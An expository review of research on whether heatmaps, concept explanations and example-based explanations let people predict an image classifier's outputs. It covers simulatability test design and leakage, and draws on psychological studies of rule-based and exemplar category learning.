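# Whether feature-level explanations let people predict an image classifier's behaviour on new inputs

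## The task of predicting a classifier and how it is tested

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a label from a fixed list. It receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a grid of about 150,000 brightness values. The program, now nearly always a neural network, uses these values to compute a score for each label, such as "red fox", "kit fox" or "school bus", and outputs the label with the highest score. The scores depend on millions of adjustable weights, which a training procedure tunes on labelled photographs. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows or can read it off the weights.

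Predicting a classifier's behaviour matters because a network can reach high accuracy by using features its makers never intended it to use. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) recreates a well-known case in which a network tells huskies from wolves by whether the background is snow or grass. Anyone who knew this could predict which photographs the network would get wrong. Researchers have developed many explanation methods hoping to give people this kind of knowledge. To test whether the methods succeed, we can check whether people who have studied explanations of a classifier can predict its output on images they have not seen.

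### What the explanations look like

A feature-level explanation accounts for a classifier's output in terms of image regions, visual concepts or internal features of the network. The most common form is the heatmap, or saliency map, an overlay that marks the pixels or regions that most affected the output. If the network labels a photograph of a husky "wolf", the heatmap might colour the snow bright red and leave the dog almost unmarked. The viewer still has to work out what about a marked region affected the output.

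A concept explanation shows a recurring visual pattern that the classifier uses across many images. For example, it might show a row of small crops from different photographs, all showing pointed fox ears, next to a number for how strongly that pattern raises the "red fox" score.

Feature visualisation creates a synthetic image for a single internal unit of the network. A program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until the unit responds strongly. For a unit that responds to fur, the image could show swirling orange hair but no animal.

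Example-based explanations show other images with their labels, without describing the network's internals. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use chest X-rays. Next to the patient's X-ray, the doctor sees the most similar one that the model gave either the same label or a different label. The doctor can compare the two images but has to work out alone which visible difference matters.

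### Two ways of asking for a prediction

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) gives the standard definitions, which make an idea from earlier work more precise. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person already knows the model's output on one input and predicts its output on an altered version. For the husky network, a forward test would use a new photograph, and a counterfactual test would use the old photograph with grass pasted over the snow.

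Hase and Bansal tested how well 32 undergraduates could predict a classifier's output on film reviews and on tables of personal data. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, raised accuracy on the tables by about 11 percentage points, from about 71%. Explanations that compare the input with a typical case raised counterfactual accuracy by about 10 points. No method clearly improved accuracy on the film reviews.

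It would be easier to ask people whether an explanation makes sense to them. Hase and Bansal also collected such ratings, on a seven-point scale, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. Their intervals were wide enough to allow a modest link, but on these data a high rating does not show that a user can predict the classifier.

### What a fair test needs

Some people can predict a classifier quite well without explanations, because they notice a pattern after seeing a few photographs with its outputs. Tests therefore need a baseline condition, in which participants study the same images and outputs but get no explanation. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier test of forward simulation had included one. Their participants studied 16 examples and made predictions, then studied the same 16 with explanations added and predicted the same items again. Colin and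 colleagues object that everyone does the explained round second, so practice alone could raise the score. They instead put different people in each condition, and calculate a utility score by dividing accuracy after training with explanations by baseline accuracy.

A coloured overlay might also make people look more carefully, regardless of what it marks. To check for this, Colin and colleagues added a control group whose heatmaps came from a program that marks the parts of a photograph that stand out, without using the classifier. If that group improved as much as the others, the improvement would be due to closer attention and not to anything the heatmaps showed about the classifier.

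A test can also suffer from leakage, where an explanation gives away the output on the item the participant has to predict. If a heatmap method tinted the picture red for "wolf" and blue for "husky", participants who saw the tint on the test images would score 100% without understanding the classifier. Real cases are less crude. LIME's standard display includes the model's predicted probability, which effectively reveals the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a question-answering model. The question is what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. The model's explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted, so an observer could pick the model's answer without reading the question.

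The simplest remedy is to show explanations during training and withhold them at the test, as Hase and Bansal and Colin and colleagues both do. Hase, Zhang and colleagues keep the explanations and adjust the score. They first check, for each test item, whether an observer can name the output from the explanation alone, and sort the items into leaking and non-leaking groups. Within each group they compute how much the explanation raises the observer's accuracy over the input by itself. The final score is the plain average of the two gains,

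$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1),$$

where the subscript 0 marks the non-leaking group and 1 the leaking group, so that a large pile of leaking items cannot swamp the rest. They do not count leakage as a fault in itself. By their estimate, explanations that humans wrote leaked the answer about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. For predicting an image classifier on new photographs, though, withholding seems the right choice. A method has to run the classifier on an image in order to explain the output, so anyone who holds the explanation could have had the output too.

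When explanations are withheld during the test, participants must remember what they learned, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants reported trouble with this. Colin and colleagues let people look back at the training examples during the test, while Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave one test item after every two training items.

The last requirement is a balance of correct and incorrect outputs in the test set. If a classifier is right on 90% of photographs, a person who recognises every object but knows nothing about the classifier can predict 90% of its outputs just by naming the object in each photograph. That score could be mistaken for excellent understanding of the classifier. On a test set where half the outputs are wrong, the same method scores 50%.

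It gets worse when someone has actually learned something. Let $a$ be the share of the classifier's correct outputs that a person predicts, and $b$ the share of its errors. Then

$$\text{ordinary score} = 0.9a + 0.1b, \qquad \text{balanced score} = 0.5a + 0.5b.$$

An unbalanced test can rank someone who partly understands the classifier's weakness below someone who knows nothing about it. The object-namer, who knows nothing, has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Suppose a second person foresees half of the classifier's errors but also wrongly expects an error on one in ten of the photographs it gets right, so that $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$. This person scores 70% on the balanced set, 20 points above the object-namer, but only 86% on ordinary photographs, where the object-namer scores 90%.

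Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of each kind of right and wrong output, and in their counterfactual test the alteration changed the output half the time. They also required an answer on every item, so that an explanation that helped with only a few easy cases could not score well because people skipped the rest. A balanced test contains a much higher share of errors than a working classifier makes, so people who predict 70% of outputs correctly on the test will not necessarily predict 70% correctly in daily use.

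The 50% is not quite a floor either, because it assumes a person who never misreads a photograph. A blurred picture may mislead the viewer in the same way as the classifier, so the viewer can predict the error without understanding the classifier. Balance reduces the value of guessing the true label, but experimenters still have to measure the baseline.

Another approach is to pick a task on which people have few prior opinions. Arora and colleagues used models that detect fake hotel reviews, a task people get right only about 60% of the time. No explanation method clearly helped participants predict the models. With a simple linear model, their accuracy was 53.1% without explanations and 54.5% after training with the model's word weights. But participants who had seen the weights were better at rewriting a new review to lower the model's confidence. They lowered it by 8.9 points on average,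 compared with 5.9 for those who had not seen them. A null result in forward simulation therefore doesn't show that participants learned nothing about the model from the explanations.

### What an explanation contains and what people get out of it

A complete list of a network's weights contains everything there is to know about its outputs, and no participant could use it. Colin and colleagues describe a trade-off of this kind between completeness and understandability. Guo and colleagues make a related point with a proof. For a given classifier, the input and the output together determine the explanation, so the explanation cannot add information to them. If $R$ stands for the best expected score that anyone could reach with the listed information, then

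$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}},$$

where $X$ is the input, $\hat{Y}$ the output and $Z$ the explanation. An ideal reasoner gains nothing from $Z$.

Unlike a participant who has seen fifteen photographs, the ideal reasoner in this proof already knows the statistics that link inputs and outputs to the right decision. Explanations can help only by making up for limits like the participant's, and how much they help depends on the person as much as on the explanation. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish the best attainable gain from the measured effect on people.

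*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 200 people could predict which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to noisy curves. Each curve had either a peak, which meant one class, or a valley, which meant the other, hidden in the noise. A heatmap marked where the feature lay but not which of the two it was, so participants could see the heatmap during the test without it revealing the answer. With fully correct heatmaps, participants averaged 69%, against 50% for chance, but some did very well while others stayed near chance. When the highlighted stretch overlapped the true one by only 70%, the average fell to 54% and nobody scored above 75%. The researchers do not know why so many people failed with perfect heatmaps. Some participants who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. The study deliberately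 used curves instead of photographs, because with photographs people can rely on what they see.

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) compared people with a small machine-learning program given the same material. Both predicted whether a model's output would rise if one feature of a data record rose. With LIME explanations, the program was correct 94.5% of the time after training on 16 examples, while people who had practised on 15 averaged 69%. People without explanations were at chance. The explanations contained the information needed for the task, and many participants, though by no means all, found it.

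A trained program is an imperfect gauge of what an explanation contains, because it may learn things from the data that the explanation never supplied. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, get round this by training nothing. Their proposal, from September 2026, is to turn the explanation itself into a predictor:

$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j c_j(x_j).$$

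Here $c_j(x_j)$ is the effect that the explanation assigns to the value $x_j$ of feature $j$, and $\alpha_0$ is a constant that sets the overall level. To predict the model's output for a house, one would look up the effects of its age, its number of rooms and its other features, and add them to $\alpha_0$. The score measures how closely these sums track the model's outputs on records the explanation didn't cover, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. SHAP, a method that divides each output into contributions from the features, scored 0.80 and LIME scored 0.54. After the researchers shuffled the effects among the feature values, SHAP's score fell to −0.42, so the score depends on what the explanation contains.

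Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an explanation can be informative without being comprehensible. A method that scattered its content over forty features would score well on their measure but be useless to a person. They also worked only with tables, and moving to heatmaps is not a small step, because a column such as age means the same thing in every record, while the same pixel may show snow in one photograph and an ear in the next.

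### Language models in place of participants

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In 2020, Hase, Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the observer and checked it against human judgements. The practice has since spread, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) reports that it has a serious problem, because the language model can do the classifier's job itself and largely bypass the explanation.

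Researchers gave language models the description of a text-classification task and the names of the classes, but no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. On several datasets the models still predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs, although half of those outputs were errors. Always giving the true label would have scored only 50%, so the models must also have predicted at least 40% of the errors. Adding explanations usually raised the scores slightly, and explicitly telling the models to imitate the classifier generally lowered them. People similarly tend to expect a classifier to judge an image as they would, a habit called belief projection.

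Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" and "Class 1" means that general knowledge of the task is no longer enough to predict the classifier, but an explanation can then score well by leaking the hidden names. Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately empty explanation that gave the word "surgeon" as the concept behind the output "surgeon". It scored higher than every genuine concept method because it revealed which real class each number stood for. The experiments covered only text, with models of up to 15 billion parameters that did not reason step by step, and larger models might behave differently.

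Studies still use models as substitutes for people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) trains a separate model for each type of explanation and estimates how useful that type is to humans by how much more accurate the model is than one without explanations. The models are given explanations for the test inputs as well.

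## How people learn categories from rules and from examples

Predicting a classifier's output is a sorting task. The pictures that a network labels "wolf" form one category and the pictures it labels "husky" form another. Someone who studies examples with their outputs has to work out where the boundary between these categories runs, and it may differ from the boundary between real wolves and real huskies. If the network labels a husky on snow "wolf", that picture belongs in the "wolf" category for this task.

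Psychologists have studied tasks like this since the 1950s, usually with drawings of imaginary animals or striped disks and a category boundary that the experimenter chose. They have argued mostly about whether learners store the examples themselves or a rule that summarizes them. An explanation could help in either case, though under different conditions.

### Comparing a new picture with remembered ones

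On the exemplar account, people learn a category by remembering some of its members, called exemplars. They classify a new item by how much it resembles these exemplars, without using a definition or an average member. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) proposes that the probability of putting an item in a category equals the item's summed similarity to that category's exemplars divided by its summed similarity to all remembered exemplars.

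To get the similarity of two items, Medin and Schaffer give each feature a number between 0 and 1 and multiply the numbers. A mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but a factor near zero for being alive brings the whole product close to zero. Multiplication also makes one close match count for more than two loose ones. Suppose every mismatched feature multiplies similarity by $s$. One remembered item that differs from the new one in a single feature, together with another that differs in three, contributes $s + s^3$. Two items that each differ in two features contribute $2s^2$. The difference is

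$$s + s^3 - 2s^2 = s(1-s)^2,$$

which is positive whenever $s$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. In four experiments with geometric shapes and schematic faces, this theory predicted people's choices better than theories in which each feature adds its own separate share of evidence. If people treat classifiers the same way, a photograph that closely resembles one they have already seen will pull their prediction strongly towards the old output.

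In the 1980s Robert Nosofsky extended the theory to features that vary by degree, such as size or brightness. His generalized context model treats every item as a point in a space with one axis per feature. A simple version has three steps:

$$d(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\,|x_k - y_k|, \qquad s(x,y) = e^{-c\,d(x,y)}, \qquad P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{y \in A} s(x,y)}{\sum_{y} s(x,y)}.$$

Here $x$ is the new item and $y$ a remembered one. The weight $w_k$ is the share of attention given to feature $k$, and the weights add up to 1. The constant $c$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, so a person with a high $c$ treats even slightly different pictures as unrelated. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so features still combine by multiplication, as in Medin and Schaffer's theory.

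In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, each photograph has two codes, the first for its background (1 for snow, 0 for grass) and the second for its animal (1 for wolf, 0 for husky). Someone has seen the classifier label a wolf on snow (1,1) "wolf" and a husky on grass (0,0) "husky". The new photograph shows a husky on snow (1,0), and $c = 2$.

| Weight on background | Similarity to the wolf on snow | Similarity to the husky on grass | P("wolf") |
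|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.17 |

The person has the same memories in every row. With equal weights, the new photograph is equally far from both old ones, so the person can only guess. With a weight of 0.9 on the background, the distance to the wolf on snow shrinks to 0.1, the distance to the husky on grass grows to 0.9, and "wolf" becomes the likely answer.

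We can therefore model a heatmap's effect as a shift in the viewer's attention weights. If the heatmap marks the snow and the grass in the training photographs, the viewer gives more weight to the background. A viewer who habitually sorts by the animal, as in the bottom row, could benefit most.

The right weights don't guarantee a good prediction, because the formula also depends on the number of examples. If the viewer had seen four huskies on grass and still only one wolf on snow, a weight of 0.9 on the background would give a probability of only 0.55. Medin and Schaffer also point out that a person who believes colour decides the category may store little about shape. Similarly, someone whose heatmaps always marked the background would have little information for predicting the next label if the network based it on the animal's ears.

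*CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) uses the generalized context model in a simulation of people predicting a classifier's outputs. The data were tables with five attributes per record, such as a wine's alcohol and sulphates. The researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud. Without explanations, the students settled on a few attributes that seemed to matter in general and ignored the rest. When bars showed how important each attribute had been for the current output, some students looked at the longest bars and tried to recall earlier wines with similar values on those attributes. This is the shift of weights in the table above, except that the weights change from one wine to the next. Other students looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the wine's values, which is a mistake because an attribute's importance depends on its value.

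When the bars also showed which label each attribute favoured, all the students eventually added up the bars. These signed bars sum at least roughly to the classifier's score, so this is a case of leakage.

Simulations based on these strategies matched people's decisions better than standard machine-learning models did. The simulations also account for forgetting by multiplying an old record's similarity by $\Delta t^{-\lambda}$, where $\Delta t$ is the time since the person saw the record and $\lambda$ is the rate of forgetting. For example, if $\lambda = 0.5$, a record seen sixteen times as long ago counts a quarter as much.

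*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) applies a similar model of the learner to a practical problem. It assumes that people decide by recalling the most similar cases they remember, so teaching them means finding a small set of cases from which they can learn as much as from a large one.

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) offers a rival account of heatmaps that doesn't rely on remembered examples. It proposes that viewers compare a heatmap with the one they would have produced themselves for a given label, and change their beliefs about the output accordingly. To test this, the researchers asked people to draw such maps, and measured starting beliefs in a group that saw no explanation. The theory describes how someone interprets a heatmap for the image whose output they are guessing. If experimenters withhold heatmaps at the test, one possibility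 is that people carry over attention weights from training.

### Rules with exceptions

The idea that people sort things by simple rules is older than the exemplar account. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998), in *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces*, explain that it lost support because most natural categories have no neat definition, and because people find some members more typical than others, which a strict definition can't account for. Nosofsky, whose own exemplar model had done well in this period, then helped revive the rule account in a looser form.

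In the revised theory, people find a rule on one feature that works most of the time and memorise the exceptions. For example, one of Medin and Schaffer's tasks had nine training items with four two-valued features, and no single feature sorted all nine correctly. A rule on the first feature got seven right, so a learner who adopted it had only two exceptions to remember. A rule on the third feature also got seven right, with two different exceptions. Someone studying the husky network might likewise conclude that snow means "wolf" except in the one picture with the sledge.

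The rule-plus-exception and exemplar models fit the average choices in this task about equally well, but they differ in how well they fit individuals' choices. In a repeat of the experiment, each participant sorted seven new items. The rule-plus-exception model reproduced the frequencies of the seven-answer patterns reasonably well, but the exemplar model reproduced them very poorly. An average can therefore differ from every individual's results. The average score with perfect heatmaps in Baer and colleagues' experiment may likewise combine the scores of people who had found a rule and people who hadn't.

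The two accounts are hard to separate in practice, because concentrating attention on one feature can make the exemplar model behave as if it followed a rule. With all the weight on the background and $c$ raised to 10, the model gives "wolf" for the husky on snow with a probability above 0.9999. An observer could not tell a person who categorised this way from one who was applying the rule "snow means wolf".

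Some experiments can distinguish between rule-based and exemplar-based theories, and *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* concludes that neither is better in every case. People tend to use rules when the items are easy to confuse and remembered examples when the items are distinct. Photographs of dogs in different landscapes are much more distinct than lines of slightly different lengths, so people probably rely a good deal on remembered examples when they predict an image classifier's behaviour. Nosofsky and Palmeri also eventually favoured a hybrid theory, in which people use both rules and remembered examples.

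### Old examples still matter when people know the rule

Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, used line drawings of imaginary animals to test whether resemblance to earlier examples still matters once people have been told the correct rule. In one version, an animal was a "Builder" if it had at least two of three features (six legs, spots and an angular body) and otherwise a "Digger". Participants had the rule on a sheet of paper in front of them throughout. They sorted eight animals five times each, with feedback, and then eight new ones without it.

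Each new animal was an old one with a single feature changed. For half of them, the change switched the animal's category under the rule, so people would classify it differently depending on whether they used the rule or its resemblance to the old animal.

The first experiment changed the animals' spots. Among animals that required a check of all three features, the 24 participants made errors on 10% of the misleading copies and 6% of the others, which is not a reliable difference. Earlier researchers had found a clear effect with the same drawings. Thibaut and Gelaes think that effect arose partly because the easiest animals, those with all three features of their category, were never among the misleading ones.

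The second experiment changed the body shape, which made the copies look more like the originals. The 20 participants got 45% of the misleading copies wrong and 3% of the others, while they could still see the correct rule.

In an experiment that extended this design, 190 students practised on either eight or twenty animals, for 40 or 240 trials. Resemblance affected them more when there were fewer animals to remember, when each animal came up more often, and when the new animals were closer copies of the old. A misleading resemblance raised errors by 38 percentage points with close copies and 12 points with looser ones, although the two groups took part at different times. Errors on the misleading animals did not exceed 50% in any condition, whereas they would have if resemblance alone had decided the answers.

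Individual people also used both rules and examples. Sixty-eight students sorted every misleading animal correctly, so they must have been using the rule, but they still took longer over these animals (about 1.7 seconds) than over the others (1.4 seconds). Participants showed no consistent shift from rules to examples with practice, which fits poorly with the proposal in *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* that learners begin with rules and later rely on examples.

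So a person who has correctly learned "snow means wolf" from a heatmap may still predict "husky" for a husky on snow if the picture closely resembles a training photo of a husky on grass. This risk is greatest when participants see the same few photos repeatedly. Hase and Bansal showed 16 examples twice each, which is closest to the condition with twenty animals seen twice. Resemblance had the least effect in that condition, so their weak results on film reviews probably have some other cause.

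### Boundaries that people can and cannot put into words

These experiments could use a sheet of paper only because someone could write the rule down. Psychologists call a category rule-based when people can state its boundary as a condition on one or a few features, such as "large squares belong to A, small squares to B." In an information-integration category, the boundary combines several features in a way that is hard to put into words. People who sort day-old chicks by sex reach high accuracy this way but cannot explain how they do it.

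Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, tested whether it helps to tell people the best strategy for each type of category. They asked 58 undergraduates to sort striped disks into A and B. The stripes varied in fineness, $x$, and uprightness, $y$, each on a scale from 0 to 100. For the rule-based categories, a disk belonged to A if its stripes were thick and tilted ($x < 75$ and $y < 75$), and otherwise to B. For the information-integration categories, it belonged to A if $y > x$, which the researchers worded as "more thick than tilted". Both boundaries allowed perfect accuracy and required equal attention to the two features.

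About half the participants in each version received the strategy in speech and in writing before they started, and saw a half-second reminder after every mistake. The rest learned from feedback alone. Everyone had 600 trials. The researchers also fitted mathematical models to each person's answers to check whether the person was using the right type of strategy, which was an "and" rule for the rule-based categories and a slanted boundary for the others.

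| Categories | Told the strategy? | Accuracy, last 50 trials | Right type of strategy, first 100 trials | Right type of strategy, last 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Yes | 82% | 8 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Rule-based | No | 65% | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Information-integration | Yes | 80% | 7 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Information-integration | No | 80% | 7 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

Instructions raised accuracy on the rule-based categories by 17 points, a very large effect of about 1.8 standard deviations. They made no difference to final accuracy, strategy or speed of learning on the information-integration categories.

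The null result is less certain than the positive one. The pandemic stopped the study at 58 of a planned 104 participants, and the 95% interval for the effect on information-integration accuracy runs from −0.69 to 0.72 standard deviations, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Accuracy in those groups also rose by only about 10 points over the whole session, which left little for instructions to improve. Rosedahl and colleagues answer that fewer than half of these participants began with the right type of strategy, so instructions could have raised that share but did not.

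Rosedahl and colleagues think the instruction "more thick than tilted" fails because it feels like comparing apples and oranges. People can judge the stripes' thickness and tilt, but they can't subtract one from the other by eye. A robot that could measure both would follow the instruction perfectly, and written as a formula, $y > x$, it is shorter than the rule that people found so useful.

Surprisingly, people without instructions did much worse on the rule-based categories (65%) than on the information-integration ones (80%). The researchers attribute this to people trying rules on single features first and seldom thinking of combining two. They cite an older experiment in which participants sorted 100 lines five times, in a new way each time, and almost never used a combination of length and slant. Instructions helped so much because they supplied a rule that few people would have found.

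Rosedahl and colleagues interpret these findings through COVIS, a theory that people have two learning systems. One tests rules that people can put into words. The other uses practice and feedback to gradually link an item's appearance to a response, outside the person's awareness. Other experiments also support this interpretation. Delaying feedback by a few seconds harms information-integration learning but not rule-based learning, while doing a second demanding mental task at the same time harms rule-based learning but not information-integration learning.

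The results are hard to explain with a pure exemplar account. Both sets of instructions told people to attend equally to thickness and tilt, so if instructions worked only by changing attention weights, they should have helped both groups equally. The rule-based group benefited from being told to combine the two features with "and". A heatmap can mark snow and a dark muzzle as important, but it can't show whether the classifier needs both to output "wolf" or just one.

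Directing attention may be enough for learning a category boundary that depends on a single feature. Monkeys learn such boundaries faster than ones that combine two features, although they have no language, while pigeons learn both at the same rate. Rosedahl and colleagues suggest that monkeys are better than pigeons at attending to one feature and ignoring the rest, which a heatmap is also meant to help viewers do.

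They also expect instructions to be more useful outside the laboratory, even for information-integration categories. Their disks had two features, both relevant and visible at a glance. An X-ray contains much irrelevant detail, so telling learners where to look could save them a lot of time. Instructions may also provide a crude rule that works better than guessing. Expert judgements of calcifications in a mammogram are hard to put into words, but a novice can start with the rule that five or more in a cubic centimetre call for further examination.

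### When a feature-level explanation should help

A feature-level explanation is a kind of instruction for reproducing a classifier's outputs. The instructions in Rosedahl and colleagues' experiment were about as good as explanations get, since they were short, correct and complete, and people saw them again after every mistake. They still helped only when the boundary was a short rule. Heatmaps are vaguer than these instructions, and experimenters often remove them before the test. Heatmaps should therefore help people predict a classifier's outputs mainly when its boundary is close to a short rule about features that people can see.

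In the exemplar formula, a feature can affect people's judgements only if they can see differences in it. If a viewer cannot tell two values of feature $k$ apart, then $|x_k - y_k|$ is zero for that viewer, and raising $w_k$ changes nothing. A network may rely on a fine texture that no one notices even when a heatmap marks its exact location.

An explanation's benefit also depends on what people would have found without it. If the rule is obvious from the examples, participants in the baseline condition find it too, and the utility score stays near 1. The largest gains should come from rules that are easy to apply but hard to discover. The network that uses snow to distinguish huskies from wolves seems like a good candidate, because the background is easy to see but people focus on the animals when asked to classify them.

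The closest thing to a test of whether explanations help more when they match the category boundary again uses tabular data. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict a small neural network's outputs for wines or mushrooms described by six attributes. Some people saw weights, which are multiplied by the attribute values and then summed. Others saw a decision tree, a branching set of if-then rules, and some saw both in turn. Weights helped most with the wines, where each attribute's effect was roughly proportional to its value, while trees helped most with the mushrooms, where the effects were not proportional.

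The wine result contradicts the prediction only at first sight. A weighted sum of several attributes isn't a short rule, and a boundary of that form on striped disks would be a textbook information-integration category. But the table showed each value as a number and a bar, so people had measurements, as Rosedahl and colleagues' robot did, and could do the arithmetic, if only approximately. Several of the 24 students in a preliminary study described doing so. A photograph doesn't come with numbers for how snowy it is or how pointed the ears are, so the wine result probably won't carry over to images unless the explanation supplies them.

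An explanation that people must remember has to be shorter than one they can look up. In the same study, people who had learned from trees predicted significantly worse once they could no longer see the explanation, while the predictions of those who had learned from weights did not decline in the same way. One student in the preliminary study recalled a threshold as 0.56 when it was 0.72.

To test the prediction on images, researchers would have to measure how closely a short rule matches a classifier before they measure how well people do. Otherwise they could call any boundary simple once people had learned it. They could ask one group to label visible features in each photograph, such as snow, ear shape or muzzle colour, then find the best rule that uses at most two of these features and record what share of the classifier's outputs it reproduces.

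Suppose this share is 95% for one classifier and 60% for another, and people without explanations predict both equally well. If heatmaps then raised accuracy by the same amount for both, the prediction would be wrong. It would also be in doubt if people could correctly state a short rule that reproduces nearly all of the outputs, and could see the features it mentions, but still predicted no better than the baseline group. Before rejecting the prediction on those grounds, the researchers should check whether the errors fall mainly on photographs that closely resemble a training picture with the opposite output, since Thibaut and Gelaes's participants made this kind of error even with the rule in front of them.

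## Teaching a category by pointing out its features

Researchers have often tried to teach people a real category, such as a species of butterfly, by marking the features that matter in pictures. They then test people on new pictures without the marks. These experiments are evidence on whether marked features help people learn a category boundary, which they also have to do to predict a classifier, although the boundary in these experiments is the true one rather than the classifier's.

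### A program that picks the pictures and marks them

*Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) introduces EXPLAIN, a teaching program that chooses which pictures to show using a model of the learner from an earlier program, STRICT. The modelled learner holds one hypothesis at a time, such as "orange wings with black veins mean Monarch", so this is a rule model, not an exemplar model. The learner keeps the hypothesis if it sorts the next picture correctly. Otherwise the learner switches at random to another, favouring those with fewer and less confident mistakes so far.

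In the two-category version, each mistake multiplies a hypothesis's weight by

$$P(y \mid h, x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\, h(x)\, y}}.$$

Here $y$ is the true label of picture $x$, written as 1 or −1. The sign of $h(x)$ is the label the hypothesis predicts, and the size of $h(x)$ is its confidence. The constant $\alpha$ sets how consistently learners follow their hypothesis. The experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$, so a hypothesis that was wrong with a confidence of 2 keeps 27% of its weight, and one that was wrong with a confidence of 0.2 keeps 48%. The program adds one picture at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the learner's expected error.

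STRICT tends to pick odd-looking pictures, so EXPLAIN also favours pictures that resemble the rest of their category and pictures whose highlights are sharp and cover a small area. As the formula is written, these two preferences scale the weights of all hypotheses equally. They change which pictures the program shows, but the model doesn't describe how a highlight changes what a learner believes.

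The highlights come from a neural network trained on the same pictures. Its last convolutional layer produces 64 grids, each showing where one learned feature is present. The program adds up the grids, weighting each by how much it counts towards the correct label, so the result is brightest in the areas that count most towards that label.

Mac Aodha and colleagues used three sets of pictures:

- 2,224 photographs of five butterfly species, three of which look alike
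- 1,125 cross-sectional scans of the retina, either healthy or with one of two conditions
- 717 handwritten examples of three Chinese characters

Each combination of picture set and teaching method had about 40 participants, recruited online. They labelled 20 teaching pictures and saw the correct answer after each. In the groups with explanations, the highlight also flashed on and off over the picture every half second. Everyone then labelled 20 new pictures without feedback.

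| Teaching method | Butterflies | Retinal scans | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures, label only | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| Random pictures, label and highlight | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| STRICT's pictures, label only | 65.0% | 64.6% | 51.9% |
| EXPLAIN's pictures, label and highlight | 68.3% | 72.4% | 46.4% |
| Guessing | 20% | 33% | 33% |

The two groups with random pictures differed only in the highlights, so they give the clearest comparison. Highlights added about 12 points on the scans and the characters but only 2 on the butterflies, and a 2-point difference could easily be chance in groups of 40. The paper reports averages without significance tests. The scans were unfamiliar to participants but well aligned, so the highlights could clearly mark the signs of each disease. The butterflies appeared in varied poses.

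EXPLAIN taught the Chinese characters less well than random pictures with highlights did. Its fourth teaching picture showed the same character as the third but looked very different, and most learners got it wrong. The program had measured similarity using the network's features. Mac Aodha and colleagues then had 51 people group the characters by appearance and used those groupings instead. They also checked the highlights by hand and steered the program away from the 128 bad ones. EXPLAIN's accuracy rose to 65.4%, compared with 53.1% for STRICT with the same groupings. They made both changes at once, so it isn't clear which one mattered, but the network's features are at least a doubtful guide to which pictures people will find alike.

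### Whether the marks have to be in the right place

A flashing highlight might help simply by making people look harder. *SCOUT* (2020) describes a test of this with two warbler species that people cannot tell apart by colour alone. Learners studied ten pairs of photographs in which everything was dark except the regions that indicated one species rather than the other. They then scored 95% on new photographs, compared with 60% for learners who saw randomly chosen regions and 77% for learners who saw the whole picture lit. Lighting only random regions also hid most of the bird, so the 18-point gap between the first group and the whole-picture group is the better measure of the benefit.

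Experiments with more species found smaller benefits. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), 26 graduate students learned to tell apart pairs of bird species and got feedback on their mistakes. They scored 71.1% when told only that they were wrong, 74.3% when also shown an ordinary heatmap, and 78.8% when shown which part of the bird would have to change for the network to prefer the other species. Even the largest of these differences reached only 87% confidence, short of the usual 95%.

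*Making Heads or Tails* (2022) reports a test of 25 people on 155 pairs of species. The *SCOUT* method, which had produced 95% on one pair, averaged 77.4%. A new method that tries to mark the same body part on both birds averaged 80.5%. When the experimenters chose photographs on which the new method matched body parts better, it scored 82.1%, and the two older methods fell to between 62% and 65%. That selection exaggerates the gap, and the test had no group that learned without marks. Still, the result makes sense if people learn by comparing, because marking the beak on one bird and the wing on the other doesn't show the learner a difference.

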